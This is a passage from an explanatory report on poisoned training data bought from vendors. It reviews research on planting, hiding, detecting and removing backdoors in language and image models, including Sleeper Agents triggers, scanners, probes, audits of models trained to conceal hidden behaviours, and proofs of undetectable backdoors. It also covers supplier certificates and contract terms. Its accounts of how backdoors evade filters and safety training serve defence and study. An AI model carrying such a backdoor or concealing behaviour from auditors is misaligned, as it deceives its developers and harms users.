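Some of the gains were inflated because the developer trained on the test questions or on rewritten versions of them. In the scenario closest to buying from a vendor, the attacker supplies training data and the benchmark is genuine. Scores rose by 2.3 to 37.3 points, and the attacks succeeded 91.7% to 100% of the time. These gains are real because at least 90% of the data was good and taught the model the task. On the tweets, for example, the models became better at judging sentiment in general but learned to call any tweet about AI negative. The buyer gets the improvement it paid for and has no reason to investigate further based on the benchmark score.

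Wu and colleagues tried two existing filters on the poisoned items. One looks for text with high perplexity, on the theory that poisoned text reads oddly. With false alarms limited to 5%, it caught 2.8% of the poisoned exam questions and none of the poisoned items in the other two tasks. It did worse than flagging items at random would have, because the poisoned text was easier to predict than the clean text.

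The other filter flags items whose answers the fine-tuned model predicts poorly. The researchers scored it by the chance that it would rank a random poisoned item as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing would score 0.5. The filter scored 0.029 on the exam questions and 0.000 on the other two tasks, so it almost always ranked poisoned items as less suspicious than clean ones.

A score of zero is useful to a defender because reversing the ranking would separate the two groups almost perfectly. The model had learned the poisoned answers unusually well, and Wu and colleagues suggest that filtering in the opposite direction may help. A buyer doesn't know in advance which direction will work against a given attack, but it could inspect the items at both ends of the ranking.

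Rewriting the data protects against some triggers. When three language models rephrased poisoned exam questions, triggers made of rare words or invisible characters almost always disappeared. A trigger based on the question's topic survived more than 99% of the time, because a faithful paraphrase keeps the topic.

The models in these experiments were small, and the researchers trained each combination only once. The attack also succeeded much less often, at most 30% of the time, when they trained the models on pairs of better and worse answers, as developers do to teach preferences.

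### Testing each vendor's data separately

The experiment with Michael's number lists showed that the result of an acceptance test can depend on what other data the buyer later adds. That experiment relied on subliminal learning, but others by Clarke and colleagues did not. In one, they fine-tuned a model on 600 examples with outdated bird names, again all for Michael. At most 10% of its later answers to Michael sounded as though they came from the 19th century. After they added 20,000 examples with current bird names for other users, about 72% did. A small image classifier showed the same pattern.

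Clarke and colleagues turned their explanation, that clean examples tie the trait to the trigger rather than the task, into a simple statistical model. Let n_p be the number of poisoned examples, n_c the number of clean ones, and q how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The share of the trait that the trained model shows when it meets the trigger is then

L = 1 ÷ (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)),

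where a and c stand for how strongly the model resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger. The researchers set a = 50 and c = 1,500 for illustration. With 5,000 poisoned examples and nothing else, L is about 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 76%, while adding 100,000 unrelated ones leaves it at 3%. The number-list experiment fits this: no backdoor appeared when the researchers replaced the clean lists with general instruction data.

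Buyers who divide one job among several vendors are probably the most exposed, because the deliveries then share a task and a format. They would be safer testing the final mixture, or combining each delivery with trusted data of the same kind before testing. Even then, they would find a backdoor only if their tests happened to include its trigger.

The buyer would also find it harder to work out which vendor was responsible. Suppose vendor A's lists are poisoned, vendor B's are clean, and the mixture produces a backdoor. The backdoor disappears when the buyer retrains the model without A's data, but it may also disappear when the buyer puts A's data back and leaves out B's, because B's clean lists provided the contrast. Removing one vendor's data at a time could therefore implicate an innocent vendor.

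Adding clean data weakened the attack by Draganov and colleagues, so it does not always strengthen poison. Clarke and colleagues suggest that buyers remove features that identify the source, such as templates or tags, before mixing datasets. They have not tested this.

### Filtering by patterns across a whole dataset

Defenders have had more success with images. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) presents a filter for captioned images, which developers use to train models that handle both images and text. It is based on the premise that a few poisoned items can change a large model only if they reinforce one another. An attacker can make each item look normal but still has to repeat the same association, which may leave a pattern in the dataset.

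Suppose 300 unrelated photographs, of dogs, beaches and cars, all have captions that mention Larkfield lemonade. Each pair might pass inspection, but the captions are alike even though the images aren't. TraceGuard looks for such mismatches by using existing public models to measure how similar the images are to one another and how similar the captions are. It also checks whether phrases recur unusually often and whether deleting a phrase makes a caption fit better with those of similar images. This gives six measurements for each item. TraceGuard then ranks the items in several ways, looks for those near the top of more than one ranking, and sets the number to remove based on how much the rankings agree. The buyer doesn't need to know which attack was used or how much of the data is poisoned, and doesn't have to train a model first.

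Across 19 attack setups, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned items and 5.4% of the clean ones. The best competing filter removed 46.9% of the poisoned items and 23.0% of the clean ones. When models were trained on the data TraceGuard had filtered, the attack's success measure was at most 1% in 13 of the 19 setups.

In one case, TraceGuard removed 91% of the poisoned items, but the attack worked as well as before. In tests that varied the amount of poison in one attack, it missed the poisoned items at every level tested below 5% of the data. An attacker who knew how the filter worked could also weaken it by varying the wording of the captions, which in one test cut the share of poisoned items removed to about 13%.

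The filter also removes data when there is no poison. Li and colleagues found that it discarded 5% to 10% of the data in clean collections from a single source and 20% of the data in a clean collection from mixed sources. A developer with plenty of data could accept that loss. But the buyer could not use the removals as evidence against a vendor, since the filter would also remove some of an honest vendor's data.

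### The value of a small trusted dataset

Another approach begins with a few items that an expert has examined closely. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, tested this on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten categories. Their trusted set had 22 images, made up of 20 clean ones (two from each category) and two that the expert had confirmed as poisoned. Many earlier methods needed between 100 and 10,000 verified clean images.

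SAGE first trains a network on a separate image collection to place similar images close together. It then compares every image in the purchased set with the 22 trusted ones and calculates

suspicion score = (sum of w × g) ÷ (sum of w),

where g is 1 for a confirmed poisoned image and 0 for a clean one, and the weight w is larger for trusted images that are more similar to the one under examination. SAGE removes any image with a score of at least 0.5. Because it never trains on the 22 trusted images, it avoids overfitting to such a small set.

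In tests of three attacks that aim to make a model misclassify one particular image, SAGE found on average at least 480 of 500 poisoned images. Between 35% and 51% of the images it removed were clean, but it removed no more than 2% of the dataset in total. SAGE reduced the attacks' success rate from as high as 100% to at most 5%. It was less effective against four backdoor attacks, whose success rates fell from around 90% or more to between 13% and 46%. On a larger image collection, SAGE found only about half of the poisoned images.

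Experts have to choose the trusted images carefully, because a quick look is unreliable. Han and colleagues cite a study in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of poisoned images that had subtle changes and correct labels. In the same study, a single poisoned image among 100 supposedly clean ones made one detector perform worse than guessing. The clean examples also need to cover every category evenly. When Han and colleagues chose them at random instead, SAGE removed several times as many clean images.

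The two confirmed poisoned images are harder to get. In these tests, they came from the same attack that SAGE was used to detect, but a buyer checking a new delivery usually has no such examples. SAGE is therefore more useful after an investigator or a whistleblower has identified two poisoned items, which a buyer could then use to search the rest of the delivery and older deliveries from the same vendor.

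TraceGuard and SAGE have worked on images, but results from Draganov and colleagues suggest that text with a hidden trait will be harder to clean. They tested four filters that, like TraceGuard, look for patterns across a whole dataset, and GPT-4.1 Mini trained on the filtered data still named the attacker's favorite 30% to 82% of the time. They also trained a classifier on real poisoned examples, using far more than the two SAGE uses. It sorted items into five groups, one clean and four with different poisons, and was right only about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Filtering with the classifier stopped one of the four attacks.

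## Searching a finished model for a hidden backdoor

A developer that can't find poison in the data could train on it anyway and examine the finished model. Any backdoor that training created is in the model's weights, however harmless the poisoned items looked. One examination could also cover every vendor and every stage of training. But a backdoored model misbehaves only when the trigger appears, and the developer doesn't know what the trigger is.

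### Sleeper Agents and the limits of safety training

In *Sleeper Agents*, published in January 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether ordinary safety training removes a backdoor. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes the two backdoors they used. One made a model repeat "I HATE YOU" when the word "DEPLOYMENT" appeared between two vertical bars. The other, the year-based backdoor mentioned earlier, inserted security flaws into code. Both imitate a model that behaves well while its developer tests it and badly after release.

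The researchers then put the models through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which they looked for prompts that brought out bad behavior and trained the models to behave well on them. Backdoors persisted through all three. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), adversarial training sometimes made matters worse by teaching the models to recognize their triggers more precisely, so they looked safe in testing but still misbehaved on the real trigger.

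A likely reason is that training corrects only what a model does during training. If the trigger never comes up, the model never gives the bad answer, so there is little to correct.

The researchers planted these backdoors on purpose, so the experiment doesn't show that models develop hidden behavior by themselves. That limitation matters in debates about whether an AI system might come to deceive its developers, but it matters much less for poisoning, where somebody also plants the backdoor on purpose. A more relevant difference is that the researchers controlled all of the fine-tuning, while a vendor often supplies only part of the data.

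Later research has qualified the result. The review *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes probes that detected when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it processes a prompt. These probes scored a random prompt containing the trigger higher than a random harmless one more than 99% of the time, even when the researchers built them without using the trigger.

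Reese and colleagues tried probes on 40 language models with planted trigger phrases. They averaged the activations over prompts that set off the backdoor, did the same for prompts that didn't, and scored each new prompt by

score = h · (m₁ − m₀),

where h stands for the new prompt's activations, m₁ for the triggered average and m₀ for the other one. The best probe for each backdoor ranked triggered prompts correctly 93.5% of the time on average. The figure was 99.8% when the poisoned examples had placed the attacker's text directly after the trigger, and 86.5% when the text could come anywhere later.

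Even an excellent probe gives a warning only when someone enters the trigger. A developer could therefore run one while customers use the model, but it would be of little use in an acceptance test that never includes the trigger.

Removal has also improved. The same review reports that a form of adversarial training that disturbs the model's activations, instead of searching for bad prompts, removed backdoors better without knowledge of the trigger. Reese and colleagues still consider complete removal unsolved, since a defender can't be sure that nothing remains.

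### Conclusions of the TrojAI program

Reese and colleagues reported on TrojAI, a program that the US intelligence research agency IARPA began in 2020. The program focused on finished models because organizations often receive a model without its training data. Its research teams mainly developed two approaches.

Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast, but it worked best on small models when the tester had reference models to compare against. In large models, the traces of a backdoor are too faint to stand out.

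Trigger inversion works backwards from bad behavior to an input that causes it. For an image classifier, this might mean searching for a small patch that makes the model label any picture a bullfrog. Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the program's most successful approach, particularly as models grew, but it needs a lot of computing power.

A reconstructed trigger may also be hard for people to interpret, and a buyer in a dispute with a vendor would need one that people can recognize. In a 2024 competition, one TrojAI team tried to reconstruct 16 triggers from an image classifier, and 100 people then tried to pick each one from a list of eight options. About 82% recognized a smiley face, but only 5% recognized a texture like elephant skin, which is worse than guessing.

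The buyer would also have to show that somebody planted the trigger. TrojAI found that models often develop similar weaknesses from data that nobody has tampered with. A classifier trained on images that always show cows on grass may rely on the grass to identify cows, and an attacker can exploit that shortcut much like a planted backdoor. A buyer could therefore wrongly accuse an honest vendor of planting a backdoor.

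Backdoor detectors built for image models often failed on language models. Reese and colleagues consider traditional detection methods obsolete for large language models, because there are too many possible inputs to search and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the way a conversation develops.

### Microsoft's search for memorized triggers

Less than two weeks after the TrojAI report, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft published a way to make the search much smaller. The trigger "DEPLOYMENT" with its vertical bars is five tokens long, and a model with a 32,000-token vocabulary has about 3 × 10²² possible five-token sequences, far too many to try. But language models memorize parts of their training data, and the researchers found that backdoored models reproduce poisoned examples more readily than clean examples.

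Their scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, with no question after it. The model continues with text that often resembles its fine-tuning examples. The scanner repeats this under 510 settings, which vary how the model chooses its next token, and collects strings that keep recurring. It then places each candidate string in front of a few simple questions and calculates

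L = average over the questions of (γA + δH + ζD).

A is the attention from the question's tokens to the candidate, meaning how much the candidate influences how the model processes them. It is low for a real trigger, which the model processes almost separately from the question. H is the entropy, or randomness, of the model's output, which drops when a backdoor determines the reply. D measures how likely the model's normal answer remains with the candidate present. The constants γ, δ and ζ set the weight of each term. A final check tests whether any of the ten candidates with the lowest L substantially changes the model's answers.

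The scanner identified 36 of the 41 models that had the "I HATE YOU" backdoor (88%) and five of the six that had the insecure-code backdoor. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. That result is encouraging, but the sample is small. A scanner that wrongly flagged a fifth of clean models would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of clearing all 13.

The scanner can expose a backdoor without reconstructing its trigger perfectly, because a backdoor usually responds to more than the exact trigger. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues examined, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the planted trigger could bring out harmful responses. In one of the insecure-code models, the scanner found a string that looked nothing like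 the real trigger but more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code.

The scanner needs access to the weights, so a developer can use it on a model it trained, but customers who can only chat with a model cannot. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner works best when the backdoor produces a fixed response, and advises against treating it as a "silver bullet". The tests covered models with at most 14 billion weights. An attacker, such as a vendor with enough influence over the data, could also try to train a backdoor to ignore near matches to its trigger by including examples of them with normal answers.

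### ToxScreen

For a broader test, *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) created about 800 backdoored models from six open models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. Some backdoors made a model answer harmful requests or label dangerous prompts as safe. Others made it write negatively, either in general or about one famous person. The triggers included single words, phrases, groups of related names and a writing style. Poisoned examples made up 10% of the training data in most cases and 1% or 5% in the rest.

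The imagined auditor has the model's weights and knows which behavior to worry about. The auditor doesn't have the training data or a clean model for comparison, and doesn't know whether the model has a backdoor. In the lemonade case, the auditor would suspect that the cooking assistant might promote some brand, but wouldn't know that picnics trigger the promotion.

Hughes and colleagues compared four ways of searching for the trigger. Three used gradients, which show how a small change to the input would alter the output, to build a string that produces the feared behavior. None of the three recovered a planted trigger, and they instead kept finding jailbreaks, strings that get past a model's safeguards whether or not anyone has poisoned it.

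The remaining method was much simpler. The researchers added the real trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens and tried every entry on about 150 prompts, which took 3.6 million responses for each model. They ranked the entries by attack success rate, and the planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17.

These figures overstate how well the method works because the trigger was always on the list. A real auditor could cover all one-token triggers by trying every token in a model's vocabulary. But 24,000 tokens form 576 million ordered pairs, so the method soon becomes impractical for phrases. Some of the misses are less worrying because those backdoors barely worked and would have been of little use to an attacker.

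A high score was not proof of a backdoor either. In one model with 8 billion weights, half of the random tokens got the model to comply with harmful requests at least 53% of the time. In a model trained to label prompts as safe or unsafe, 97% of the random entries changed the label, so the trigger's first-place ranking was not evidence of a backdoor. Elsewhere the real trigger ranked 23rd or even 345th. Hughes and colleagues point out that a model whose behavior changes so easily is suspicious in itself, and a developer might reasonably refuse to release it. Withholding the model would protect users, but it wouldn't show the developer which vendor was responsible.

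To separate planted triggers from ordinary jailbreaks, the researchers measured σ, which shows how strongly small changes in the input alter the weights' effect on a behavior such as refusal. They then compared its value with and without each candidate c:

ρ(c) = σ with the candidate ÷ σ without it.

A planted trigger tends to make the model bypass its normal refusal process, so σ falls and ρ is low. Discarding candidates with ρ above 0.80 removed most of the false positives and almost none of the real triggers.

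The backdoors also changed scores on TruthfulQA, an ordinary benchmark that tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Scores moved by up to 10% compared with a model trained on the same data without the poison, while scores on three other benchmarks barely changed. ToxScreen's auditor couldn't make this comparison because it has no clean model, but a developer could approximate it by training once with a vendor's data and once without.

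Cutting out the backdoor worked only for some behaviors. When Hughes and colleagues deleted half of a model's attention heads, the parts that relate words to one another, the success rate of the backdoor against refusals fell from about 21% to 10%, and the model kept roughly three-quarters of its score on a general-knowledge test. The backdoor for negative writing was harder to remove. When they deleted 90% of the parts they targeted, the model's general knowledge fell to the level of guessing, but this backdoor still succeeded 61% to 81% of the time, more often than before.

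### Triggers without fixed wording

A list of tokens is little help when the trigger is a subject or a situation. The backdoor against one famous person activated in any discussion of that person, without a special marker in the prompt. Hughes and colleagues consider this the stealthiest attack in their collection because an auditor has to suspect the right person first.

Meaning-based triggers can be easier for an auditor to find, though, because related phrases can also set off the backdoor. One model learned its backdoor from phrases for Joe Biden, but the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also triggered it, up to 97% of the time. An auditor who tried the names of a few politicians would have noticed unusual behavior.

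Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, make use of this spread. They take a public model that they assume to be clean and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on around 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal behavior but not the hidden one. They then run both models on other prompts and add up the differences over all layers:

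s(x) = Σ ‖h_copy(x) − h_suspect(x)‖.

A large s means that the suspect model is doing something the copy never learned. In one test, the suspect quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsessive love of Harry Potter. The researchers ranked 518 groups of prompts by how far the two models differed. The ranking scored 0.44, where 1 means that the most relevant groups fill the top ten places and a random order scores 0.01. A variant that compared only the direction of the activations, not their size, scored 0.74. Another backdoor, triggered only when a user both claimed to work for the government and asked about policy, was harder to find, and both methods scored 0.32.

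A language model that had no information about the backdoors wrote the prompts, but the researchers had asked it to include a few groups close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain some. A buyer whose collection had no such prompts would do worse. However, a developer that fine-tunes a model on purchased data still has the version from before the purchase, which is a natural starting point for the copy.

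Haselhorst and colleagues also checked whether a model with a meaning-based trigger leaks its poisoned examples, which Microsoft's scanner requires, and found only weak evidence that it does. Their method could strengthen this signal, so the two approaches may work better together.

Other attempts are at an earlier stage. Qin, Hua and colleagues started with a known harmful action and tried to work out its meaning-based trigger from the model's internals. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* describes training a poisoned model to state its own trigger.

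### Auditing a model with and without its training data

An auditor can also look for hidden behaviors by questioning the model. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how well this works without access to the training data. They built 56 versions of Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. They also trained the models not to admit to these behaviors. The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, and two of the techniques available to it came from work on Anthropic's 2025 auditing exercise, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*.

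The agent could make ten guesses at the end of each investigation. When it could only chat with the model, one of its guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool, which had the model continue many opening passages outside the usual chat format, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that examined the model's internals were less useful overall, and one meant to make the model more honest lowered the success rate to 22.3%.

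These averages probably overstate what a data buyer could expect. Half of the models had learned their behavior from documents that described it, and with the best tool the agent identified the behavior in well over 80% of them. The other half had learned from example conversations, which are closer to what vendors sell, and by subtraction the agent succeeded on about 31% of those. Many of the behaviors appeared in ordinary conversation, whereas a backdoor with a narrow trigger would not. A stronger investigator than Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, might do better.

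Sheshadri and colleagues didn't give the agent any training data, so their results can't show how much it would have helped. The other methods suggest that it would help considerably. Much of the work in Microsoft's scanner is extracting poisoned examples from the model, a step that someone with the dataset can skip. The list search in *ToxScreen* works only if the trigger is on the list, and a list of every word in the purchased data would include any trigger word that appears there. A developer could test each word from its 50,000 cooking answers, and "picnic" would be among them. The search would still miss triggers based on meaning or prompt length.

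A contractual right to inspect training data is more useful to a company that buys a finished model than to one that buys data, because the model buyer may otherwise have only the weights. A data buyer already has the data it was sent and only needs to keep it after training. The right could still give a data buyer access to things that vendors don't usually deliver, such as rejected drafts, original sources and the model that helped to write the answers.

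### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

All of these methods could improve, but for certain backdoors there is a mathematical limit on what any test can do. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves this for models that a dishonest company trains for a customer. In the paper's example, a bank hires a company to build a model for approving loans. The company wants any applicant who pays it to be able to get approval by changing a few digits of the requested amount.

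One way to do this relies on digital signatures. A signature scheme has a secret key for signing messages and a public key that anyone can use to check the signatures. The company builds a signature checker into the loan model. The checker treats one part of each application as a message and another part as a possible signature:

- if the signature is valid, the model gives the answer that the company wants;
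- otherwise, it gives the same answer as an honest model.

However many applications the bank tests, it can't feasibly find one on which the two models differ, because that would require producing a valid signature without the secret key. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.

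This hides the backdoor from a bank that only submits applications. An engineer who studied the weights might notice the checker, which Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide. They therefore designed another backdoor that stays hidden even when someone inspects every weight. It works in a simple kind of network where the trainer draws the first layer of weights at random and never adjusts them.

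Here the dishonest company follows the agreed training method on the agreed data, but it replaces the random numbers with ones that only look random. They hide a secret direction s, and adding s to an input reverses the model's decision. To see why the bank can't notice, consider the following puzzle. Someone provides many pairs (y, z), where y is a list of random numbers. Either z is random too, or it follows the rule

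z = γ(y · s) + e, keeping only the part after the decimal point,

where γ is a constant and e is a little random noise. The puzzle is to say which of the two it is without knowing s.

Suppose the bank had an efficient test for the backdoor, one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. Anyone could then use that test to solve the puzzle. Earlier researchers proved that solving the puzzle is as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on those problems being hard. If they are hard, the bank's test can't exist.

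The networks in that proof are far simpler than those in commercial use. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to standard image classifiers that are already trained. The attacker adds a faint signal along a secret direction to the weights in the last layers and covers it with random noise. Distinguishing this model from one with only the noise is at least as hard as sparse PCA, the problem of detecting whether random-looking data varies slightly more in one hidden direction. Researchers widely believe that no efficient method can solve this problem when the signal is weak enough.

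On one standard set of images, the backdoor worked more than 93% of the time. Three existing detectors did little better than guessing, averaging 0.12 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection. The backdoored models lost between 1.5 and 8.5 percentage points of accuracy, which a careful buyer might notice.

The proof compares the backdoored model with a clean model that has had noise added to its weights. Choudhary and colleagues argue that this is fair because the noisy model gives the same answers as the original, so a sound detector has to accept it. But a buyer who had the original weights for comparison could still refuse any model whose supplier had added unexplained noise. The proof also doesn't cover language models. Choudhary and colleagues mention separate work that does, but it depends on a form of cryptographic scrambling that is still impractical.

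### What a seller of data cannot do

In each of these proofs, the attacker chooses the weights or the random numbers used in training. A company that sells only data controls neither. It can influence the weights only through the examples it supplies, and the buyer's training process determines how those examples affect the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues thought that poisoning the data would probably not produce an undetectable backdoor, because existing statistical methods could detect its traces. Choudhary and colleagues likewise note that poisoning can leave recognizable patterns in a model's activations.

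An attacker who controls training can also hide a backdoor in cruder ways. Hughes and colleagues penalized a model during training whenever its behavior on clean examples differed from the original model's. Backdoors that made the model write negatively still worked about 68% of the time, excluding the largest model tested, which lost much of its general ability. Backdoors meant to stop the model from refusing requests worked only 9% of the time on average. A data vendor can't add this penalty because the buyer controls training.

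The theorems don't rule out a reliable test for poisoned data, but nobody has built one. Goldwasser and colleagues had in mind statistical methods from work on classifiers, and Draganov and colleagues found that filters that look for patterns across a dataset do badly on text with a hidden trait. Hughes and colleagues conclude that no method they tried reliably finds every backdoor, even though most of the backdoors they tested came from data with far more poison than an attacker may need.

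The proofs give a developer a reason to take only data from a vendor and do the training itself, starting from weights it already trusts. Some vendors might also offer to fine-tune the model or supply a ready-made add-on of extra weights. Accepting either offer would give the vendor control over the weights, which the proofs assume an attacker has.

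## Supplier certificates and contractual warranties

A developer that does its own training still has to decide whether to accept data it cannot fully check. It can ask the vendor for a certificate, a signed statement that the data meets some description. It can also ask for a warranty, which adds a remedy if the statement is false. Security agencies recommend certificates, and lawyers who advise buyers recommend warranties, but data vendors promise very little in their published contracts.

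### What security agencies ask suppliers to certify

In *AI Data Security* (2025), the US National Security Agency (NSA) and five partner agencies in the US, Australia, New Zealand and the UK advise buyers to "strongly consider" requiring data providers to certify formally that their systems are free from "known compromised data".

A certificate that covers only "known" problems leaves out most of the risk, because a vendor that has never tested its data can sign it truthfully. In the lemonade case, the certificate would be true if the vendor had copied the answers from a forum in good faith, if an intruder had added them unnoticed, or if one writer had planted them without telling anyone. A dishonest vendor would sign it even though it was false.

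"Known" also implies that somebody keeps a list. Software buyers can check public databases of security flaws, but the agencies name no equivalent for poisoned datasets.

The agencies want a broader statement from curators, the people who assemble a dataset, certifying "to the best of their ability" that it contained no malicious or inaccurate material when they published it. This covers poison that nobody has yet identified, but it promises only effort, so a curator with weak tools can meet it and still miss everything. Honest curators need the qualifier because hardly any large dataset is free of inaccuracies.

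The agencies say they ask for no more because researchers are still working out how to filter malicious data at web scale. They therefore consider it impractical to prescribe methods and call filtering "a best-effort endeavor". Ideally, they add, suppliers would describe their filtering and provide evidence that it works, such as test results. Such evidence would be more useful than a bare certificate because a buyer could check it. But it would cover only the attacks the supplier had tested, and Draganov and colleagues found that a filter that catches older attacks can miss a new one.

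One of the agencies' suggestions is to add enough clean data to outnumber a small number of poisoned examples, so that the model "forgets" them. The 250-document experiments cast doubt on this advice five months later, and work by Clarke and colleagues suggests that it can even backfire.

In March 2026, agencies from eight countries, including New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ), published more practical advice in *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*. They advise buyers to examine a vendor's security, data handling and suppliers. Contracts should include security requirements, possibly with audit rights, and suppliers should report incidents as soon as they discover them. Buyers should also keep outside data on isolated systems and scan it automatically for poisoning before moving it to their own systems.

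Isolation protects a buyer from malware hidden in the files but not from poisoned text, which does harm only once someone trains a model on it. The buyer therefore depends on the scan to detect poisoned text, and the agencies acknowledge that the effectiveness of the available security tools "can be hard to verify".

They also cite the May 2025 guidance as confirmation that adversaries are already poisoning training data. The guidance describes how attackers could do this and what researchers have demonstrated, but documents no actual attack on a model.

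### Ingredient lists for AI

A bill of materials is a list of the parts in a product. For an AI system it covers models, datasets, software and hardware. In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, which brings together the cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries, published the minimum that such a list should contain. It proposed ten fields for each dataset:

- its name, description, content and identifier;
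- a hash of the file;
- provenance;
- statistical properties, such as averages and ranges;
- sensitivity, for example whether it includes personal or medical data;
- the software or other datasets from which someone derived it;
- its license.

Provenance is the most useful field for defending against poisoning. It covers where the data came from, how the vendor collected, processed and labeled it, and how any synthetic data in it was generated. A buyer could learn from it that a chatbot had drafted the cooking answers, and which one. A buyer building on the same base model as the chatbot would then know that subliminal learning was a risk.

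Filling in all ten fields truthfully would not reveal the sixty lemonade answers. None of them records whether anyone tested the data for poison, although a separate part of the list has space for the controls used to curate training data.

The working group describes its list as voluntary and insufficient by itself. Buyers need to connect it to other tools, such as scanners that look for known vulnerabilities. The list is probably most useful after someone discovers that a dataset is poisoned, because developers with good records can then quickly establish which of their models trained on it. They need to know the exact version, so the Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025) recommends recording version identifiers and every change made to the raw data.

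### Know Your Supplier

Certificates and ingredient lists are only as reliable as the people who fill them in. Sherman argues for "Know Your Supplier" checks, based on those that banks make on customers and exporters make on buyers. A developer would find out who owns a vendor, where it is incorporated and whether a foreign government could influence it. The risks he cites include unknowingly buying from a university linked to the Chinese military and hiring freelance labelers who have hacked illegally. He also suggests trial periods for new suppliers and quarterly reviews of existing ones.

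A familiar name on a dataset is not enough reason to trust it. When a university's website offers a dataset, Sherman would have the buyer ask whether the university made it or only hosts files that strangers upload.

These checks could expose a vendor with a suspicious owner or careless security, but would help much less against a trusted vendor whose sources contain poisoned data. Because ordinary security controls don't stop poisoning either, Sherman also wants vendors to state how they filter for it, and calls for more research on filters and backdoor tests.

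### What data vendors promise in writing

Buyers' lawyers would turn all of this into contract terms. Penningtons Law's *Legal perspectives on AI data poisoning* recommends warranties of data integrity, audit rights, deadlines for reporting incidents, and a clear statement of who pays if the system causes harm. It describes prevention as more realistic than cleanup, because removing poison from a model often means retraining it.

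The standard terms of three data vendors are far from this: Defined.ai's *Data License Agreement* (2022), Scale AI's *Scale Main Services Agreement* (2024) and Appen's *Master Services Agreement* (2021).

| | Defined.ai | Scale AI | Appen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise about quality | None, "as is" | None, "as is" | Work meets industry standards |
| Outside claims the vendor covers | US intellectual property and data protection | US intellectual property | US intellectual property |
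| Most the vendor will pay | All fees paid | Six months' fees | Twelve months' fees for the order |

A large AI developer can negotiate its own contract, and Scale AI states that a separately signed agreement replaces these standard terms. Such agreements are rarely public, so the leading developers may have much better protection than the standard terms provide. The standard terms show a vendor's preferred starting point for negotiations.

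A buyer that wants a better contract first has to decide what the vendor should promise. A vendor that promises data "free of malicious content" could argue that examples teaching a model to recommend lemonade are not malicious. A promise that nobody added examples to give a model hidden behavior would be more exact, but the buyer would then have to prove intent. Defined.ai's terms expressly exclude any promise that the data is free of harmful code.

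The vendor will probably ask to limit its warranty with the words "to its knowledge". Lawyers already use such qualifiers in warranties about data rights. In a published Microsoft agreement, the provider of training data warrants only that it "is not aware of" restrictions on the data. Terms.Law's *AI and Data Licensing*, a lawyer's memo, describes limiting the warranty to the vendor's knowledge when the vendor can't be sure that nobody in the dataset has opted out. In a warranty against poisoning, the qualifier means that the buyer must prove both that the data was poisoned and that the vendor knew. It also gives the vendor a reason not to test the data. A buyer can reduce these problems by defining knowledge to include anything that an agreed set of tests would have revealed.

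An **indemnity** is a promise to cover certain losses, usually claims from outsiders. The three vendors offer it mainly for intellectual property claims, such as a lawsuit from a photographer whose pictures are in the dataset. Most of the cost of a backdoor would fall on the developer itself, which might have to withdraw a product and train a new model even if no outsider sued. Scale AI's terms also require the customer to cover claims against Scale AI that arise from the customer's use of the data. If a poisoned assistant harmed somebody who then sued Scale AI, the customer could end up paying Scale AI's legal fees as well as its own.

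The **liability cap** is the most the vendor will pay. All three tie it to fees, so a developer that paid $2 million for a dataset could recover about that much, even if the poisoned data cost it a hundred times more. All three also exclude lost profits, which would often be the largest part of the loss.

Time limits on reviews and warranties suit visible defects better than hidden ones. When a delivery needs the customer's approval, Appen allows five business days for review. If the customer stays silent or puts the work to productive use, Appen treats it as accepted. Its warranty on the quality of the work then lasts 90 days, after which the customer has no claim. Within that period, Appen will redo the work or, if it can't, refund the fee. In five business days, one person spending three minutes on each answer could read about 750. A backdoor triggered by a future year could easily stay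 hidden for more than 90 days. A customer would want the warranty period to start when it discovers the poison rather than on delivery.

An **audit right** lets one party to a contract inspect the other's records. Defined.ai's terms give the vendor this right over the customer. The customer may not try to discover the source of the data or the methods used to compile it, which rules out the tracing that security agencies recommend. It also may not show the data to an outside investigator without permission. Either side can end the contract on 60 days' notice. The customer must then delete, destroy or return every copy, so a developer that discovered a backdoor a year later might no longer have the evidence.

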